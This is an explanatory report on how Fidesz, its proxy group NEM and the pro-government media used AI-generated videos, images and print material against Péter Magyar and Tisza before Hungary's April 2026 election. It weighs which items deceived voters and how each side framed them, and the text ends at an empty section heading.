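# AI-generated disinformation in Hungary's April 2026 parliamentary election

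## What was at stake in the election, and who controlled the information voters saw?

On 12 April 2026, Hungarian voters removed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán from office after sixteen years. In the months before the vote, Orbán's party, Fidesz, and groups allied with it published many videos and images made with generative AI, software that produces pictures, sound, video or text on request. Most of this material attacked the main challenger, Péter Magyar, and his party, Tisza, or warned that a change of government would bring war. Voters saw the same messages on state television, on billboards and in official letters.

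### The parties and the stakes

Orbán governed Hungary from 1998 to 2002 and again from 2010. Fidesz, a national-conservative party that runs together with the small Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP), won two-thirds of the seats, the majority needed to change the constitution, at four elections in a row. Hispán (2026) reports in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* that Fidesz used those majorities to amend the constitution, redraw the electoral system and choose the leading figures of the constitutional court, the prosecution service and the media regulator. Hispán, a Spanish politician who led the observers from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, calls the result an "electoral autocracy", meaning that voters can still change the government but the ruling party has built itself lasting advantages. Orbán used the term "illiberal state" in a 2014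 speech. Hispán sits with the centre-right EPP group, and Tisza belongs to the same European party family, so Fidesz supporters have some reason to see the harsher term as a political rival's judgment.

Magyar, a former Fidesz member and the ex-husband of former justice minister Judit Varga, was part of that system until February 2024. He broke with the party after it came out that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man involved in a child-abuse case. Tisza (the name abbreviates the Hungarian for "Respect and Freedom") is centre-right and pro-European. It took almost 30% of the vote in the June 2024 European Parliament election and soon led Fidesz in independent polls. Most of the older opposition parties then stood aside to avoid splitting the vote. Only five parties registered national lists, the fewest since 1990.

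Three of the five were small. The Democratic Coalition (DK), a social-liberal party led by Klára Dobrev, had been the strongest opposition party before Magyar appeared. The Two-Tailed Dog Party (MKKP) is a satirical party. Our Homeland (Mi Hazánk) is a far-right party led by László Toroczkai. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has barred him from both platforms since 2019, apart from a few days in December 2024.

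Fidesz campaigned on the war in neighbouring Ukraine. Orbán told a rally on 15 March, "We have to choose who will form a government: me or Zelenskyy?" The translation is from the *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) by ODIHR, the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Tisza campaigned on corruption, public services and what it called a change of regime. The outcome also mattered outside Hungary, because the EU had suspended part of the country's funding over the rule of law and Orbán's government had held up EU aid to Ukraine and the renewal of sanctions on Russia.

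### The result, and two ways of counting it

Each voter living in Hungary normally has two votes. One is for a local candidate in one of 106 constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. The other is for a national party list, and parties with at least 5% of the list vote share another 93 seats. Votes for losing candidates and the winner's surplus votes also count towards the party lists, and Hispán notes that this has repeatedly enlarged the biggest party's majority.

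Turnout reached 79.6%, above the previous high of 70.5% in 2002, according to the Hungarian statistics office's summary, *Országgyűlési választások Magyarországon* (2026). Tisza, a new party, won 71% of the seats in parliament, according to the final count in bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026).

| Party | Party-list vote | Constituency vote | Seats (constituency + list) |
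|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.18% | 55.26% | 141 (96 + 45) |
| Fidesz–KDNP | 38.61% | 36.72% | 52 (10 + 42) |
| Our Homeland | 5.63% | 5.72% | 6 (0 + 6) |

DK won just over 1% of the list vote and MKKP less than that, so neither entered parliament.

Writers on the election often quote one Fidesz percentage without saying which vote they mean. For example, *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, gives Fidesz 36%, which is near both its constituency vote and its list vote inside Hungary before the postal ballots. The final list vote was two and a half points higher. The gap comes largely from Hungarians without an address in the country, most of them in Romania and Serbia, who vote by post and only for a list; 84% of their ballots went to Fidesz.

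### Television, print and the online press

Hungarians who wanted to read criticism of Orbán could find it in minutes, but those who just switched on the television or picked up a local paper mostly got the government's view. In Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), six civil-society organisations put the pro-government share of traditional media at over 80%. They judged these outlets markedly one-sided and the independent ones largely balanced, leaning slightly towards the opposition.

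ODIHR measured the imbalance itself on six television channels from 9 March. On the news of M1, the state channel, the government received about 43% of the airtime and Fidesz another 22%, while Tisza received about 29%. Airtime alone is weak evidence of bias, because an incumbent government makes more news than its challengers. M1's tone is stronger evidence, as it covered the government and Fidesz neutrally or favourably and Tisza mostly negatively. ODIHR found the same pattern on two private channels, TV2 and Hír TV, and on Hír TV the government and Fidesz together received 80% of the airtime.

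Hír TV belongs to KESMA, a pro-government foundation that owns several hundred newspapers, stations and websites. The state was also the country's largest advertiser, and Hispán reports that it spent disproportionately on friendly outlets. Eastblog's *Hungary Ahead of the 2026 Elections*, a University of Vienna commentary, reports that no independent national print daily or terrestrial radio station was left, and that government-affiliated buyers took over Blikk, the most widely read tabloid, in 2025. ODIHR found that Blikk favoured Fidesz during the campaign, though less than the news site Origo did.

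Outside the pro-government media, voters could get news from two private television channels, RTL and ATV, whose coverage ODIHR rated as balanced overall, and from sites such as Telex, 24.hu and hvg.hu. Their reporters had trouble getting into government press events, which required an invitation. Tisza was also hard to scrutinize. It communicated almost entirely through Magyar, and ODIHR saw no Tisza candidate at the few local debates its observers attended.

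Kužel (2026), in *Captured vs. Fragmented. What Hungary and Bulgaria Reveal About Modern Elections*, reports that M1 halted its news on 7 July 2026 and broadcast a notice apologising for years of lying. Parliament had elected Magyar prime minister two months earlier, so the notice is better evidence of what the people now in charge think of the old M1 than of what its former editors believed.

### Facebook and the money behind it

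The opposition was shut out of much of the older media, so it reached voters mainly online. ODIHR describes Facebook as by far the most popular platform in Hungary, with Instagram and TikTok growing.

Fidesz had built a second apparatus there. Political Capital writes that the party set up, trained and financed a group of political influencers, indirectly with public money. The best-known such group is Megafon. Organisations formally separate from the party came next. The most important for AI is the National Resistance Movement (NEM), which made a series of AI videos about Magyar. In 2025 Orbán also launched the Fight Club, a private Facebook group of around sixty thousand supporters who took instructions on which posts to like and share, and the Digital Civic Circles, a looser network of closed groups.

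Paid advertisements were the main way these messages spread until autumn 2025, when Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU. Political Capital estimates that Fidesz-affiliated advertisers spent EUR 9.2 million on the two companies' platforms in the first nine months of 2025, or 87% of all Hungarian political advertising there. That implies that everyone else, including opposition parties, independent media and charities, spent about EUR 1.4 million. The Fidesz-affiliated total includes spending by government agencies, friendly media and nominally independent groups as well as the party and its politicians. Fidesz might dispute this grouping, which Political Capital justifies by saying that they all ran the same campaign.

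Fidesz and its satellites spent nearly €2.5 million on Facebook between 23 August and 21 September 2025, more than half a year before Hungary's election, according to Bodi and Weiler (2025) in *My Europe*, a Deutsche Welle column. All Czech parties together spent less than €500,000 in the same weeks, although the Czech Republic is similar in size and its parties were nearing the end of a general election campaign. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, Fidesz spent four times as much as all the Hungarian opposition parties combined.

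It is harder to say what the money achieved. Magyar had not paid for any political advertisements since entering politics, but Telex's social media specialist found that his page had the highest organic reach in the country every month (organic reach is the number of accounts that see a post without paid promotion). During the campaign, Fidesz politicians posted twice as much as Tisza's candidates but reached between a third and a half as many people. Fidesz therefore entered 2026 dominant in television and print but weaker on Facebook than its budget suggests, and it had lost the paid advertising that had made up the difference.

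### Five terms

People in Hungary argued about "deepfakes" throughout the campaign and often meant different things by the word. A *deepfake* is a video, image or recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, the Fidesz campaign director, posted a realistic deepfake in which Magyar appears to describe Tisza's supposed plans for pensions. An AI-generated film about an invented soldier is not a deepfake, because no real person appears in it.

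A *cheapfake* misleads without AI, through ordinary cutting, false captions or selective quotation. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary*, a press brief based on the work of the fact-checking site Lakmusz, describes one example. The youth wing of Fidesz circulated a clip in which the Tisza politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi appears to call for the return of compulsory military service. The editor had cut the start of his sentence, in which he said the situation in Hungary did not require it. NEM later put the same clip inside an AI video, so cheapfakes and AI-generated content cannot always be separated.

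*Disinformation* is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Intent is hard to establish because outsiders have to infer it. When Foreign Minister Péter Szijjártó attacked a "pro-war" statement by NATO Secretary-General Mark Rutte, the supposed statement joined two sentences from different parts of a speech and left out that Rutte was talking about peacekeeping after a settlement, which is hard to do by accident. A month earlier, Viktor Orbán had claimed that Brussels wanted to abolish a Hungarian loan scheme for young workers, when the European Commission had only written that the loan might be less effective for people with little education. The text alone doesn't show whether his claim was deceit or a hostile reading.

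A *proxy organisation* is a formally separate body that campaigns for a party. NEM fits this description closely because one of its founders, Gábor Szűcs, was a candidate on the Fidesz list. Hispán objects to such groups mainly because the public could not easily find out who paid for them or how much they spent.

*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* means that accounts act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Journalists at Telex uncovered around 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles, some with AI-generated portraits, that liked Fidesz politicians' posts in a coordinated way. The Fight Club's activity looks similar from outside, but it was coordinated without being inauthentic, because its members were real supporters whom Orbán had recruited in public.

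### Who gathered the evidence, and what Fidesz thought of them

Much of what is known about AI in this campaign comes from a few closely linked Hungarian organisations. Lakmusz checked politicians' claims and searched the platforms for advertisements and fakes. Political Capital analysed campaign strategy and spending. According to the byline of *Russian disinformation campaigns against Hungarian opposition figures*, Lakmusz belongs to the Hungarian Digital Media Observatory (HDMO), the national branch of EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. Political Capital also works with HDMO. Its study of Fidesz's defeat (Political Capital, 2026) carries a notice that the EU financed the work through HDMO and that the views are the authors' own.

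The Fidesz camp considered that funding close to disqualifying because the party was campaigning against Brussels. MCC Brussels (2026), a think tank aligned with Orbán but not part of Fidesz, made this case most fully. A month before the vote, it accused Lakmusz of helping to create a "moral panic" about deepfakes. It argued that isolated manipulated images deserved scrutiny, but that there was no evidence of a systematic campaign capable of influencing a national election, and that commentators were lumping satire, propaganda and foreign interference together.

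The last complaint has some merit, but "isolated" is wrong, because Fidesz and Orbán had posted AI videos on their own official pages. Lakmusz was also less alarmed than the phrase "moral panic" implies. It considered most of the government side's AI content easy to recognise, and it checked Tisza as well, finding for instance that the party's programme wrongly presented some prices as having risen 15- to 24-fold since 2010. MCC Brussels also doubted the polls that put Tisza far ahead, but Tisza won the list vote by more than 14 points.

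Orbán's government set up the Sovereignty Protection Office in 2023 to investigate foreign influence. According to a Court of Justice of the European Union press release (2026) on the European Commission's case against Hungary, the Office may demand any information, including personal data, and pass it to other authorities, and no court can review how it uses these powers. Hungary's Constitutional Court took a milder view in 2024, reasoning that the Office cannot issue binding decisions. Political Capital's *Sovereignty Protection Office against Átlátszó and Transparency International Hungary* records that the Office had by then begun to target the investigative site and the anti-corruption group named in the title. In February 2026 the Office claimed that two organisations, financed largely by the European Commission, were trying to influence the election with a "disinformation narrative".

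A 2025 bill would have gone further by cutting off organisations on the Office's list from nearly all their income, Hungarian or foreign, but Fidesz did not pass it. Mérték (2026), a media-monitoring group with an obvious interest in the matter, thinks the huge turnout at that summer's Pride march deterred the government. It also thinks the bill showed what critics could expect if Orbán won again.

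The monitors therefore had a stake in the result, which is a reason to treat their characterizations with caution. Their factual claims are easier to test, since many of the videos, advertisements and original speeches are public. ODIHR's observers, who were outside this group, also monitored 99 political actors on Facebook and Instagram, and reported with concern that AI was being used for "domestic disinformation" and attacks on opponents.

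## What AI-made videos did Fidesz and its allies publish?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Fidesz, its politicians and NEM published at least eleven AI videos that drew a large audience or set off a public argument. Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and artificial intelligence in the Hungarian election campaign*, listed them for Political Capital two days before the vote. In order of publication, they were:

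| Date | Publisher | Content | Plays on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Oct 2025 | NEM | Cartoon tale about Tisza | 28 million |
| 11 Oct | Viktor Orbán | Zelensky advertises the Tisza app | 1.2 million |
| 13 Oct | Fidesz parliamentary group | Magyar smashes a cardboard Orbán | 239,000 |
| 17 Oct | NEM | Magyar in a straitjacket | 7.4 million |
| 28 Oct | Balázs Orbán | Magyar describes pension cuts | 500,000 |
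| 31 Oct | NEM | Magyar drags a young man off to the army | 10 million |
| 6 Nov | NEM | Zelensky tracks the app's users | 10 million |
| 28 Nov | NEM | Von der Leyen tells Magyar where to drive | 9.2 million |
| Late Dec | NEM | A "Tisza Santa" brings harmful gifts | 17 million |
| 4 Feb 2026 | Viktor Orbán, then NEM | Von der Leyen telephones Magyar | 1.8 million and 3.7 million |
| 18 and 19 Feb | Fidesz Budapest, then Fidesz | A girl waits for her father, whom captors execute | 700,000 and 818,000 |

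The study's English edition misprints the date of the tracking video as "November 613". The later Hungarian edition, Political Capital (2026), has 6 November.

Play counts don't measure how many people watched a video. Advertisements for the Santa video reached at least 1.9 million Facebook accounts, far fewer than its 17 million plays, and the cartoon's 28 million plays come to more than three for every eligible voter in Hungary. NEM's seven entries on the list total about 85 million plays, compared with about 5 million for everything posted by Fidesz and its politicians. NEM paid to promote all its AI videos, which explains much of the difference.

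The list is not complete. Telex's *Fidesz and AI* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 NEM was already buying views for videos that showed Magyar as Barbie's boyfriend Ken, waving a Pride flag beside other opposition politicians, or sailing down the river Tisza with Zelensky in a plastic bathtub. A news report carried by Columbia Gorge News in October noted that other NEM videos featured invented people complaining about Magyar's supposed plans. Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026) quotes Lakmusz journalist Zsófia Fülöp as saying that the governing side had used AI before, "but now it's massive".

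### Obvious and hidden AI

Whether a video like this deceives anyone depends partly on whether viewers can tell that AI made it. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two elections of 2024, including fact-checkers, journalists and political consultants. They sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. They call an obvious attack a "deep roast", after comedy roasts, and use "deepfake" only for an attack that hides the AI. The ordinary meaning of "deepfake" is broader and includes the bathtub video.

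The Indian campaigners in the study mostly wanted to persuade people, and they often left it obvious that they had used AI because a convincing fake could bring a lawsuit or ruin their reputation. One consultant deliberately made a candidate's portrait cartoonish and said that people who understand the story "do not care whether the image is real". This account fits most of NEM's videos well, although campaigners have reasons to describe their own work as honest, and these ones worked in a very different country. Viewers could take the point that Magyar and Zelensky were friends without believing that the two had been in a bathtub together.

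The scheme covers only portrayals of politicians, so it leaves out some of the Hungarian material. Fidesz and the government also made realistic fictional videos with invented soldiers, mothers and passers-by. These scenes can look like real footage, but they don't attribute words or actions to any real person. A false quotation supports a charge of deception much better, because a viewer who believes it is misled about what a candidate said.

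It is not always clear whether a video is meant as a joke or to deceive. The Oversight Board's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált videó egy magyar politikusról* (2026), a case notice from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes an eight-second AI-generated clip of 4 November 2025 in which Magyar rages about automated campaign calls. The administrator of a Facebook page about Hungarian politics posted it, and the Board does not connect the page to any party. Nearly half of the roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing faces, but 209 users reported the clip, some for fraud or hateful conduct. Meta left it up and told the Board that it would not have added an AI label either, because the clip was meant to be funny and the election was still months away.

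### Pensions, taxes and conscription

In the autumn, Fidesz mostly attacked Tisza over domestic policy, accusing it of secretly planning to cut pensions, raise taxes and bring back conscription. The best-known evidence was a 600-page document that the news site Index presented in September 2025 as Tisza's tax programme. Mérték writes that the government built its campaign against the "Tisza tax" on Index's article and a few statements by Tisza politicians.

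In February 2026 a Budapest court found that the document had no connection to Tisza. The ruling was first-instance, according to Magyar's account in Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims*. Demény and colleagues write that a court found the alleged plans on pensions, taxes and military service to be false. If they mean this ruling, that seems too broad, because a finding that the document wasn't connected to Tisza doesn't establish what the party would have done about pensions or the army.

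On 28 October 2025, Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director and campaign chief, posted a 38-second deepfake video on Facebook. (He is not related to the prime minister.) In the video, Magyar stands at a lectern and appears to say that the current pension system is too generous and that the state needs to tax some pensions. The post had no AI label, according to *Hungary's opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video* (Komuves, Reuters, 2025).

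Magyar had never said these things, but other people had. The English edition of the Political Capital study calls the original speakers "individuals associated with the party", while the Hungarian edition, published after the election, says they had at most loose ties to it. Voters would have had good reason to ask Magyar about a call to tax pensions if it had come from a senior Tisza adviser, but little reason if it had come from an economist who once appeared at a party event.

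In either case, Balázs Orbán could have shown the original speakers. Instead the video, which is the clearest false quotation on the list, gave their words to Magyar and so presented the opinions of some people around Tisza as a promise by its leader. Viewers could not have discovered the switch from the video itself.

Magyar announced the next day that he would file a criminal complaint, accusing Balázs Orbán of making and publishing a defamatory fake video. Balázs Orbán didn't immediately answer questions from Reuters, but he wrote on Facebook that Magyar was trying to silence people who exposed what Tisza was planning. Gábor Polyák, who heads the media school at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, told Reuters that Hungarian civil and criminal law protects people against defamatory fakes, but that nobody had yet tested this kind of case in court.

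**The conscription raid.** Three days after the pension video, NEM published one in which Magyar and Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi break into a young couple's home and take the man away to be a soldier. Ruszin-Szendi, a former chief of the general staff, was Tisza's defence expert. The scene is obviously fictional, but NEM also included the Fidesz youth wing's clip of Ruszin-Szendi, cut so that he seems to call for conscription.

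The defence spokesman's full sentence, in EDMO's translation, is about the situation "today", which leaves room for conscription if circumstances change. It would be fair to press him on that, but it isn't what the clip showed. Viewers who rightly dismissed the break-in as an invention had no reason to doubt the clip, the one piece of genuine footage in the video.

Nobody could mistake NEM's two most popular videos for recordings. In one, which NEM advertised from 23 December to 1 January, a "Tisza Santa" leaves presents under a family's Christmas tree that make every generation worse off. The other was a cartoon in the style of a children's tale. Political Capital considered this style new in Hungarian political AI videos and partly credited it for the 28 million plays. If the two videos misled people, they did so through their claims about Tisza's plans, which a human animator could also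 have made.

Some of NEM's satirical videos had realistic parts. In one, Magyar floats down the Tisza river in a bathtub, whistling. State television news showed an excerpt from this video in September 2025. According to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025), the excerpt showed a reporter asking a member of the public about the tax increase that the Tisza party would supposedly bring in. Neither person existed, and the programme did not indicate that AI had made the scene.

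This is probably worse than anything in the original video. Facebook users would have seen the bathtub and understood what kind of video it was. News viewers had far fewer clues, and they expect street interviews on the news to be real.

**István Kapitány.** Fidesz politicians also spread a distorted quotation from the Tisza politician István Kapitány that made it sound as if his party were deliberately hiding its programme. Balázs Hidvéghi of Fidesz then made an AI video in which Kapitány speaks the distorted sentence. The video had an AI label, which Lakmusz described as rather inconspicuous. Many viewers who saw the label would have known that AI had produced the pictures and the voice, but still have assumed that the words were Kapitány's own.

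### Magyar's state of mind

A second group of videos presented Magyar as unstable, violent and out of touch with reality, without making any claim about policy. The pro-government press was pushing the same theme at the time. On 10 October, for example, the news site Mandiner ran a story about greetings to Magyar for World Mental Health Day.

Magyar had taken a life-sized cardboard figure of Viktor Orbán on stage at several rallies. Someone on the Fidesz side took real footage of one rally and used AI to add a sequence in which Magyar smashes the figure near the edge of the stage. Balázs Németh, the spokesman of the Fidesz parliamentary group, showed the video on *Harcosok órája* ("Warriors' Hour"), an online interview programme he hosts. He told his audience beforehand that AI had generated it.

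The parliamentary group then posted an excerpt from the programme with the comment "Péter Magyar's nerves are wearing thin". Telex reported that the group's editors had cut it so that Németh and his guest, a Hír TV journalist, appeared to be discussing a real recording. The excerpt did not include the warning and had no label. The Hungarian edition of the Political Capital study cites a fact-check of the clip by the news agency AFP, dated 17 November, five weeks after the post.

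The evidence of intent is unusually strong here. The group's spokesman had said on air that the footage was fake, and an editor working for the same group then produced a version without that warning. In the edited version, the conversation seemed to be about a real event, which accidentally cutting the warning while shortening the clip would not explain.

Gergely Gulyás, the minister heading the Prime Minister's Office, posted a similar video in the same period. A Hír TV presenter says he thinks Magyar has lost his mind, and the video cuts to an AI-generated Magyar raging in front of a computer. The words "AI-generated video" appear on screen. Telex, which was very critical of the party's use of AI, accepted that this was a much more appropriate way to use it.

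On 17 October, NEM published an AI-made video showing Magyar in a psychiatric isolation room, wearing a straitjacket and muttering to himself. It was played over 7 million times. Demény and colleagues call it dehumanising. It seems unlikely that many viewers mistook it for real hospital footage, so deception is a weaker objection than its mockery of a political opponent as mentally ill without any evidence.

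### Orders from Brussels and Kyiv

Fidesz used the slogan "He cannot say no to them" on billboards and online to suggest that Magyar would govern on behalf of foreign powers. The best-known video in this campaign appeared on 4 February 2026 on Viktor Orbán's Facebook page, where AI videos were rare, and a few hours later on NEM's page.

In the video, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen calls Magyar on a red telephone and tells him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. Magyar answers that "first the election must be won, then everything is possible". The video shows heavy rain and lightning, and Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video* compares its look to the film *Sin City*. Orbán wrote above the video that this was, for now, "only the work of artificial intelligence", but could become reality after "a bad decision" on 12 April.

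Magyar called Orbán a "petty fraudster", announced legal action and asked supporters to report the post to Meta. He also suggested that Orbán record an "original version" with Vladimir Putin on the line. The European Commission criticised the video as a misleading use of AI, according to the OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning* (2026), a short machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

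"Misleading" is hard to defend if it means that people would take the call for a real one, because Orbán had told his readers that the video was made with AI. Lakmusz lists the scene as unlabelled, which may refer to Facebook's own AI label or to the copies that NEM advertised, but it also considered the scene too plainly artificial to need a fact-check. The Commission had a better case against the message that Magyar took instructions from von der Leyen, since the video offered no evidence of any promise to her. Tisza had said that it would not send weapons or troops to Ukraine, but that statement does not cover money, so it doesn't directly answer the video.

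NEM had used the same idea in a November video, in which Magyar drives while von der Leyen directs him from the passenger seat towards war, Brussels and tax increases. The video is a political cartoon, and it was played 9.2 million times, more than the telephone call video on both pages combined.

**The Tisza app.** Two other videos portrayed Zelensky as the one in control. In September 2025, Fidesz began attacking Tisza's mobile app, claiming that Ukrainians had developed it and that its users' data had ended up with the Ukrainian leadership. On 11 October, Orbán posted a video with the words "Tiszafon. Made in Ukraine." in which Zelensky presents the app and promises that "all your data is safe with me in Kyiv". The OECD's *Hungarian PM Orban Publishes AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Zelensky* (2025) classifies this video, too, as a deepfake meant to discredit Zelensky and the opposition.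 NEM's video of 6 November shows Zelensky tracking the movements of the app's users live.

These videos added an invented role for Zelensky to real leaks of personal data. The data of several thousand Tisza volunteers leaked in October, and soon afterwards somebody unlawfully published the data of about 200,000 users of the app. Tisza's supporters had good reason to be angry and to ask how well the party had protected them. All the places where the data verifiably turned up were in Hungary. Mérték describes how Index first publicized the material, how Magyar Nemzet and Origo took it further, and how some outlets printed the list of names and a map based on it. Németh went with a camera to the house of a Tisza activist and posted that he knew who in the Budapest district had downloaded the app.

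### War

The war videos are the hardest to place, because they look realistic, have no politicians in them and describe something that had not happened.

An early example came from the government itself. The video shows the army drafting young Hungarians, all AI-generated, and sending them to the Ukrainian front, from which they return in coffins. Viktor Orbán shared it. According to an October 2025 report in The Sun (Malaysia), the government's side advertised it on Facebook and state television broadcast it. Mérték notes that nothing in the video told viewers it was fiction, and thinks it might even meet the legal definition of scaremongering. That seems doubtful for a film about an imagined future, although people who saw it on television without explanation may well have wondered what they were seeing.

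The film that caused the most outrage is 33 seconds long. The Budapest branch of Fidesz posted it on 18 February 2026 and the national party the day after. A little girl stands at a window, crying and waiting for her father. The film cuts to a battlefield in the rain, where he kneels in the mud in a Hungarian uniform, blindfolded, and somebody shoots him at close range. The caption calls the scene a nightmare for now, warns that "Brussels is preparing to make it a reality", and presents Fidesz as the safe choice. Reuters established that the makers had used Google's AI models, as Komuves reported on 19 February. (EDMO's brief places the film in January, which is a mistake.)

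The film contains no argument, so the accompanying text supplied one. According to Demény and colleagues, the argument was that Magyar had made a deal with Manfred Weber, the leader of the EPP, and that Brussels was preparing to escalate the war and wanted to send soldiers. Because Magyar couldn't refuse the EU anything, he would send Hungarians to fight and die in Ukraine.

There was little evidence for any of the steps after the alliance with Weber. Tisza said that it wanted peace, would send neither weapons nor troops, and did not support Hungary joining any armed conflict. Analysts pointed out in Daily News Hungary's *Orbán’s Fidesz under fire over sickening AI campaign video* that none of the EU governments Fidesz called "pro-war" had sent troops to Ukraine. Some NATO allies had offered peacekeepers, but only for deployment after a peace agreement. The film's scenario is conceivable,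 because parties break promises and wars spread in ways nobody planned, but Fidesz did not back up the claim that "Brussels is preparing" already.

Political Capital calls the film fully realistic, while Lakmusz thought viewers would quite clearly recognise it as AI. They may be judging different things, since a single frame of the kneeling soldier could probably pass for a photograph, but the whole film, with its cuts between the girl and the battlefield, resembles a film drama or a road-safety advertisement. Lakmusz also cited experts who warn that such content can affect people strongly even when they know it isn't real.

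Magyar called the film "sickening, unforgivable and deeply outrageous" and demanded that Fidesz remove it and apologise. People were still watching it on 10 March. A 21 Research Centre poll, published the day after the Budapest branch posted the film, suggests that the party was addressing a fear many of its supporters already had. It found that 57% of Fidesz voters said a Tisza government would lead Hungary into the war, compared with 23% of all voters and almost no Tisza voters.

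Two Facebook pages with unknown owners, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", published similar scenes. The first appeared at the end of December with the message "War takes everything away, don't risk it!", according to Lakmusz's *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar’s Trump moment*. The pages advertised only in the constituency of the justice minister, Bence Tuzson. The advertising helped the Fidesz candidate, but nobody has shown that Fidesz ran the pages.

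### How Fidesz defended the videos

Fidesz had no single agreed defence, and its politicians gave journalists short answers. Their main argument was that the pictures were artificial but the danger was real. At a government briefing on 19 February, Gulyás did not deny that the execution film was made with AI. He said that the war in Ukraine killed or seriously injured more than a thousand people every day, and that "What we see is the reality of the war." Viktor Orbán took the same position in his caption to the telephone video.

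This is a reasonable defence of using fiction. Parties have long illustrated their warnings with invented scenes, and a party that believes its opponent will bring war may show what war looks like. But Gulyás's casualty figures show only that war is terrible, which Magyar didn't dispute. They are not evidence that a Tisza government would take Hungary into one.

Balázs Orbán instead defended the pension video by saying that he was exposing what Tisza really intended. Even if he was right, the video was false about who said what. It left out the people who had actually spoken and their distance from the party, so viewers could not properly judge his claim.

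In October he also posted a realistic AI video in which a Tisza activist sends passers-by from the Tisza stand to the Fidesz one. When Telex asked why the video had no label, his office replied with a screenshot that showed one. Facebook displayed the small "MI-infó" tag (MI is the Hungarian abbreviation for AI) in its mobile app but not in a web browser. If an uploader declares the use of AI and the platform hides the declaration from some users, most of the blame lies with the platform. Telex received no answer to its other questions.

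Earlier in 2025, leading figures on the government side had opposed this use of AI. László Palkovics, the government commissioner for artificial intelligence, said the technology had no place in a campaign. Németh complained that political AI fakes were flooding the internet, and a few months later he showed one on his own programme.

Reuters found in February that Fidesz had labelled some of its AI videos but not others. The party wrote "AI-generated video" across the frames and admitted the use of AI in the prime minister's own post, so it was not trying to deceive people at every opportunity. But it clearly knew how to label a video, so ignorance can't explain why the pension deepfake and the smashed figure had no warning.

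Those two videos are the strongest cases of deception on Political Capital's list, but they were among the least watched, with about 740,000 plays together, less than 1% of the total for all eleven videos. The true share of hidden fakes may have been higher, because the study selected videos that had spread widely or caused a public argument, and so would have missed a convincing fake that nobody noticed. The conscription raid video was also deceptive and had 10 million plays, but the deceptive part was a cut in a real recording, which required no AI.

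## How did AI-made material reach posters and letterboxes?

NEM also used its AI pictures of Magyar offline. It put some on giant billboards, and shortly before the election it published a comic book called *Én, a kétarcú* ("I, the Two-Faced"). The campaign against the "Tisza tax" used print on a larger scale. The main evidence it cited was a forged 600-page "Tisza programme", which AI probably helped to write. A tabloid printed millions of free copies of a special edition about the supposed tax plans.

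### Posters and a comic book

Global Voices found posters for a comic about Magyar at bus stops in Budapest and on billboards, alongside other Fidesz advertising. In the comic, Magyar pretends to stand with ordinary Hungarians while secretly working for Ursula von der Leyen. The telephone video and the slogan "He cannot say no to them" made the same accusation, so the message at bus stops was much the same as on Facebook. Global Voices credits the comic to Fidesz, but Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely's *Túlfeszített húr* (2026) names NEM as the publisher.

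Mérték considers the comic a first in Hungarian politics. AI produced part of it, although the credits named Áron Ambrózy, known from the pro-government site Pesti Srácok, as both writer and illustrator. The credit may have misled readers about how the comic was made, but probably not about Magyar. One of the advertisements was more deceptive, because it looked like a recipe on the cooking site Mindmegette, titled "The Two-Faced's kitchen", but contained propaganda for the comic. Ten days after the election, the comic was no longer available online or in shops.

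It is unclear who paid for this material. Mérték writes that nothing could be learned about NEM's income. In October 2025 the owner of Megafon bought the company behind NEM from its founder, Bence Apáti, and the company moved into Megafon's office. This ties the posters to the Fidesz influencer network but doesn't show who paid for them.

Global Voices also doesn't say which posters carried an AI label. Not every hostile poster was made with AI. Lakmusz, for example, describes the billboards with the words "Let's not let Zelenskyy have the last laugh!" without mentioning AI. Global Voices states that AI contributed to the majority of Orbán's communications, but it gives no count, and the claim is probably too strong.

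### AI pictures in the pro-government press

Demény and colleagues write that AI-generated political images "played a dominant role" on the Facebook pages of government-controlled media. According to Mérték's summary, a separate Political Capital study of the county newspapers' pages found that Magyar Nemzet, Origo and the news sites of Mediaworks, the main pro-government publisher, coordinated their use of AI illustrations. They worked as regional newspapers do when they adapt a shared central article for each edition. Mérték's summary doesn't give the number of images, so their spread is hard to compare with that of the videos.

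The best-documented case is from March 2026. Hungarian authorities stopped a Ukrainian van carrying cash and nine kilograms of gold from Austria to Ukraine, and detained seven Ukrainians on suspicion of money laundering. The Hungarian authorities later released and expelled the seven but kept the cash and gold. Austrian and Ukrainian authorities and banks said such transports were routine.

Ripost, a pro-government tabloid, illustrated the story with an AI-generated photo. According to EDMO, the picture inflated the amount of money and made the bank employees look like mafiosi. The picture was more deceptive than most of NEM's videos because the event was real and the picture appeared as news, as the invented street interview on state television did. Lakmusz's *A van full of cash and a little help from the Russians* reports that posts with such images reached a remarkably large audience on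 Facebook, helped by reactions from almost certainly fake profiles with Scandinavian or Asian-sounding names. Lakmusz did not establish who controlled the profiles.

The Kyiv Independent's *Russia-linked disinformation campaign targets Ukraine amid tensions with Hungary* attributes the spread of these images to a Russia-linked campaign. But the Hungarian fact-checkers it cites had found them in Ripost, so readers could have seen them without a Russian operation.

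### The forged Tisza programme

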